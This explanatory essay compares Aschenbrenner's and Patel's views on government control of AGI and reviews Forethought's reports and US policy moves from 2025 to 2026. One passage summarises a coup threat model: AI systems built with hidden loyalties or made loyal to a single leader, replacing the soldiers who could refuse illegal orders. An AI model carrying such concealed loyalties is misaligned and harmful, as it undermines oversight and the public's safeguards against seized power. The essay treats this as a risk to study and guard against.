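Patel and Aschenbrenner disagreed less about the form of state involvement than their arguments suggested. Patel could accept the government helping to protect AI companies and requiring them to consult the national security adviser before starting their next training cluster. Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies, or an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He didn't expect soldiers to run the labs. Both men expected heavy state involvement if takeoff, the move from AGI to superintelligence, was fast.

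Aschenbrenner's preferred model was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government promised to buy COVID-19 vaccines before companies had finished developing them. Patel thought it was the only part of the government's pandemic response that worked, and that it worked because private companies led it.

Warp Speed is a poor guide to what Aschenbrenner and Patel still disagreed about. The vaccine companies developed competing products, and the government wanted everyone to have them as soon as possible. In Aschenbrenner's project, the companies would combine their work, and the government would reserve the military uses for itself. Patel wanted several companies to keep competing and selling their models widely, with limits on dangerous uses such as biological weapons.

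### What the public would have to bargain with

Patel asked what everyone outside the project would have left to trade ("What are they trading with us for?"). If AGI spread during takeoff, he argued, McDonald's, JP Morgan and small start-ups would all have AI workers and a stake in the new economy. But a closed project might have robot factories and decades' worth of new science before anyone else had anything it needed.

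Aschenbrenner answered, "I don't know. That'll be rough," and returned to the dangers of the alternative. He also argued that the public has little leverage over the military today, since the armed forces could already crush an uprising. Patel cited Vietnam and Afghanistan, where people with much weaker weapons had made that very hard.

Patel had the stronger argument in this exchange. Governments depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Aschenbrenner's own account of checks and balances relies on generals who refuse illegal orders. If machines replace the soldiers, whether illegal orders are refused depends on who trained the machines. His footnote about an executive who no longer needs employees applies equally to a president with no need for human soldiers.

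Aschenbrenner expected civilian uses to follow once the most dangerous period had passed. He gave the example of Boeing, which built bombers for the government and later used the technology in its 707 airliner. Patel replied that nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, whereas AI could do civilian work immediately, so the public would lose much more if it were kept inside a government project. He compared AGI to 100 million more people like the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he would welcome unless one power had them all.

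The remaining disagreement was mostly about how quickly AI would advance. In a slow takeoff, competitors can catch up and the public can acquire AI before anyone has an overwhelming advantage. In a fast one, whoever is ahead may soon control everything, and the choice is between a government monopoly and a company monopoly. Patel admitted that a company with a one-year lead would worry him, but said that Donald Trump with the same lead would too.

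### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner put security first because he thought theft would make every other safeguard useless. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questioned whether merging the companies would improve security enough to justify the concentration of power.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and with more resources. Forethought concluded that one project would probably be harder to steal from, but that it wasn't clear whether this would outweigh China's stronger motive. It also saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

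The effect of a merger on racing was just as uncertain. It would end competition between American companies and pool their chips, which might give the country more time for safety. But China could merge its own projects in response, and officials who had created a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

Forethought was more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have reasons to sell their best models, examine one another's systems and expose misconduct. A government could try to preserve some of these benefits by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But it could abandon that policy once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

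Forethought's best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good, though it called the question very unclear. It put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much more likely would care more about stopping the race between companies. Forethought also assumed regulation could control this race, and acknowledged that its conclusion might be wrong if regulation failed.

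It rejected Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project was inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $300 billion, two companies that split the market would earn $150 billion each and still cover their costs.

Forethought also suggested ways to limit the leader's advantage, such as requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, rivals would be about a year behind. If automated researchers increased it by five orders of magnitude in a year, as Aschenbrenner expected, rivals would be only about ten weeks behind. Every buyer would have to protect the weights from spies, so the rule would spread power but make the weights somewhat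 less secure.

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing a government has always required many people to cooperate, but that AI that can replace soldiers and officials could remove that need. They described three ways this might happen. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, developers could hide loyalties in systems that an army later adopts, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

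All three dangers apply to company executives as well as presidents, so private ownership doesn't remove them. The paper recommended that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best systems. Aschenbrenner's constitutional AI soldiers would need checks like these, because if only their commander can inspect them, no one else can verify that they will obey the law.

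Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined another option, in which several governments develop AGI together. Joint development might prevent any one president from controlling AGI. Forethought had no plans to continue most of this work.

### What Washington has done since

State involvement in AI can range from promises that nobody can enforce to outright ownership.

| Form | What the state controls | American example |
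|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing it can enforce | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 |
| Support for private projects | Permits and other help | Stargate, 2025 |
| Ordinary contracts | What it buys and on what terms | The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, 2025 |
| State programme with company partners | Its own computers, data and goals | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
| Compulsory orders | Whom companies must serve first | None for an AGI project |
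| Merged national effort | Research, security and military use | None |
| Nationalization | Everything, including ownership | None in AI |

A programme counts as a government project in Aschenbrenner's sense only if the state directs the development of superintelligence. A contract with a private company could qualify if it worked like those for stealth aircraft, where the Pentagon decides what the company builds and is the only customer.

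The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. He offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. The government announced no investment of its own and gained no control over OpenAI's models, so Stargate was a private project with presidential support. It is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that companies would struggle to finance a trillion-dollar cluster by themselves, although the $500 billion was a target rather than money already raised. Aschenbrenner had also warned about money from the Gulf, and one of Stargate's first investors was MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund.

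Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, which told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The programme gives the state a larger role than Stargate did, because the government sets the goals and owns many of the computers. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research, not to build superintelligence, and it gives officials no authority over the companies' own leading models.

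Both programmes fit the AI Action Plan's reliance on private industry, and neither went as far as the U.S.-China Commission's proposed "Manhattan Project", which included top-priority orders for supplies.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government was more coercive in its dispute with Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which drew on the later court opinion.

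News reports said Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Using it to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms would have replaced an ordinary contract with compulsion. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk instead. The department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days and said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

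Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling supports the department's power to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. It doesn't let officials take Anthropic's models or decide what the company builds.

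Patel could cite the dispute as evidence that private ownership limits the state. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was worth only about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although losing contractors' business could cost it more. A laboratory inside a merged national project would have had much less freedom to refuse. Competition protected Anthropic's right to say no, but it was a weak check on the military, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week.

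Aschenbrenner could answer that the dispute shows why an unelected executive shouldn't set the rules for a country's most important weapon. He could also point out that courts heard the company's case and one ruled against the government. Both readings have some force, but the military was arguing over a product it could replace, so the dispute is only a mild test of what either side would do with superintelligence.

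### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

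The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed what each company then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

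The accord is at the voluntary end of the scale. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and that a company faces no penalty for missing one of its own. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. The accord gives the state regular meetings and a public timetable to hold the companies to, but no power to stop a training run.

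The accord could still lead to something stronger. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so the national security officials Aschenbrenner expected to take an interest are now involved. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. If it did, the companies would compete under regulation, which is closer to what Patel and Forethought wanted than a merged project would be.

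### How the forecast stands

Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed yet. But the more specific version of it is far from coming true. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. By May 2026 Dubach had found no merger, no such spending and no use of the Defense Production Act for a national project. The programmes and the accord don't change those findings.

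The looser version is harder to test. Aschenbrenner told Patel that intelligence agencies would "at the very least" have to run the labs' security, but he also allowed for many kinds of partnership. If any close relationship with the government counts, almost any outcome would prove him right. A fairer test is whether officials can decide who works on the most capable models, approve or stop their training, and control who uses them. As of early December 2026, they couldn't do any of these things across the leading labs.

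He said this might change after an event he expected, either a frightening demonstration of AI, such as an autonomous attack on critical systems, or the discovery that China had infiltrated the labs. Chinese state hackers used Claude for most of the work in a 2025 hacking campaign, but the US government didn't respond by taking over Anthropic. No public evidence yet shows the kind of infiltration he had in mind.

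His forecast also depends on officials believing that superintelligence is close. People working on AI policy in Washington told Patel that nationalization was legally very difficult, but when he asked about superintelligence, they conceded that the government would probably nationalize it.
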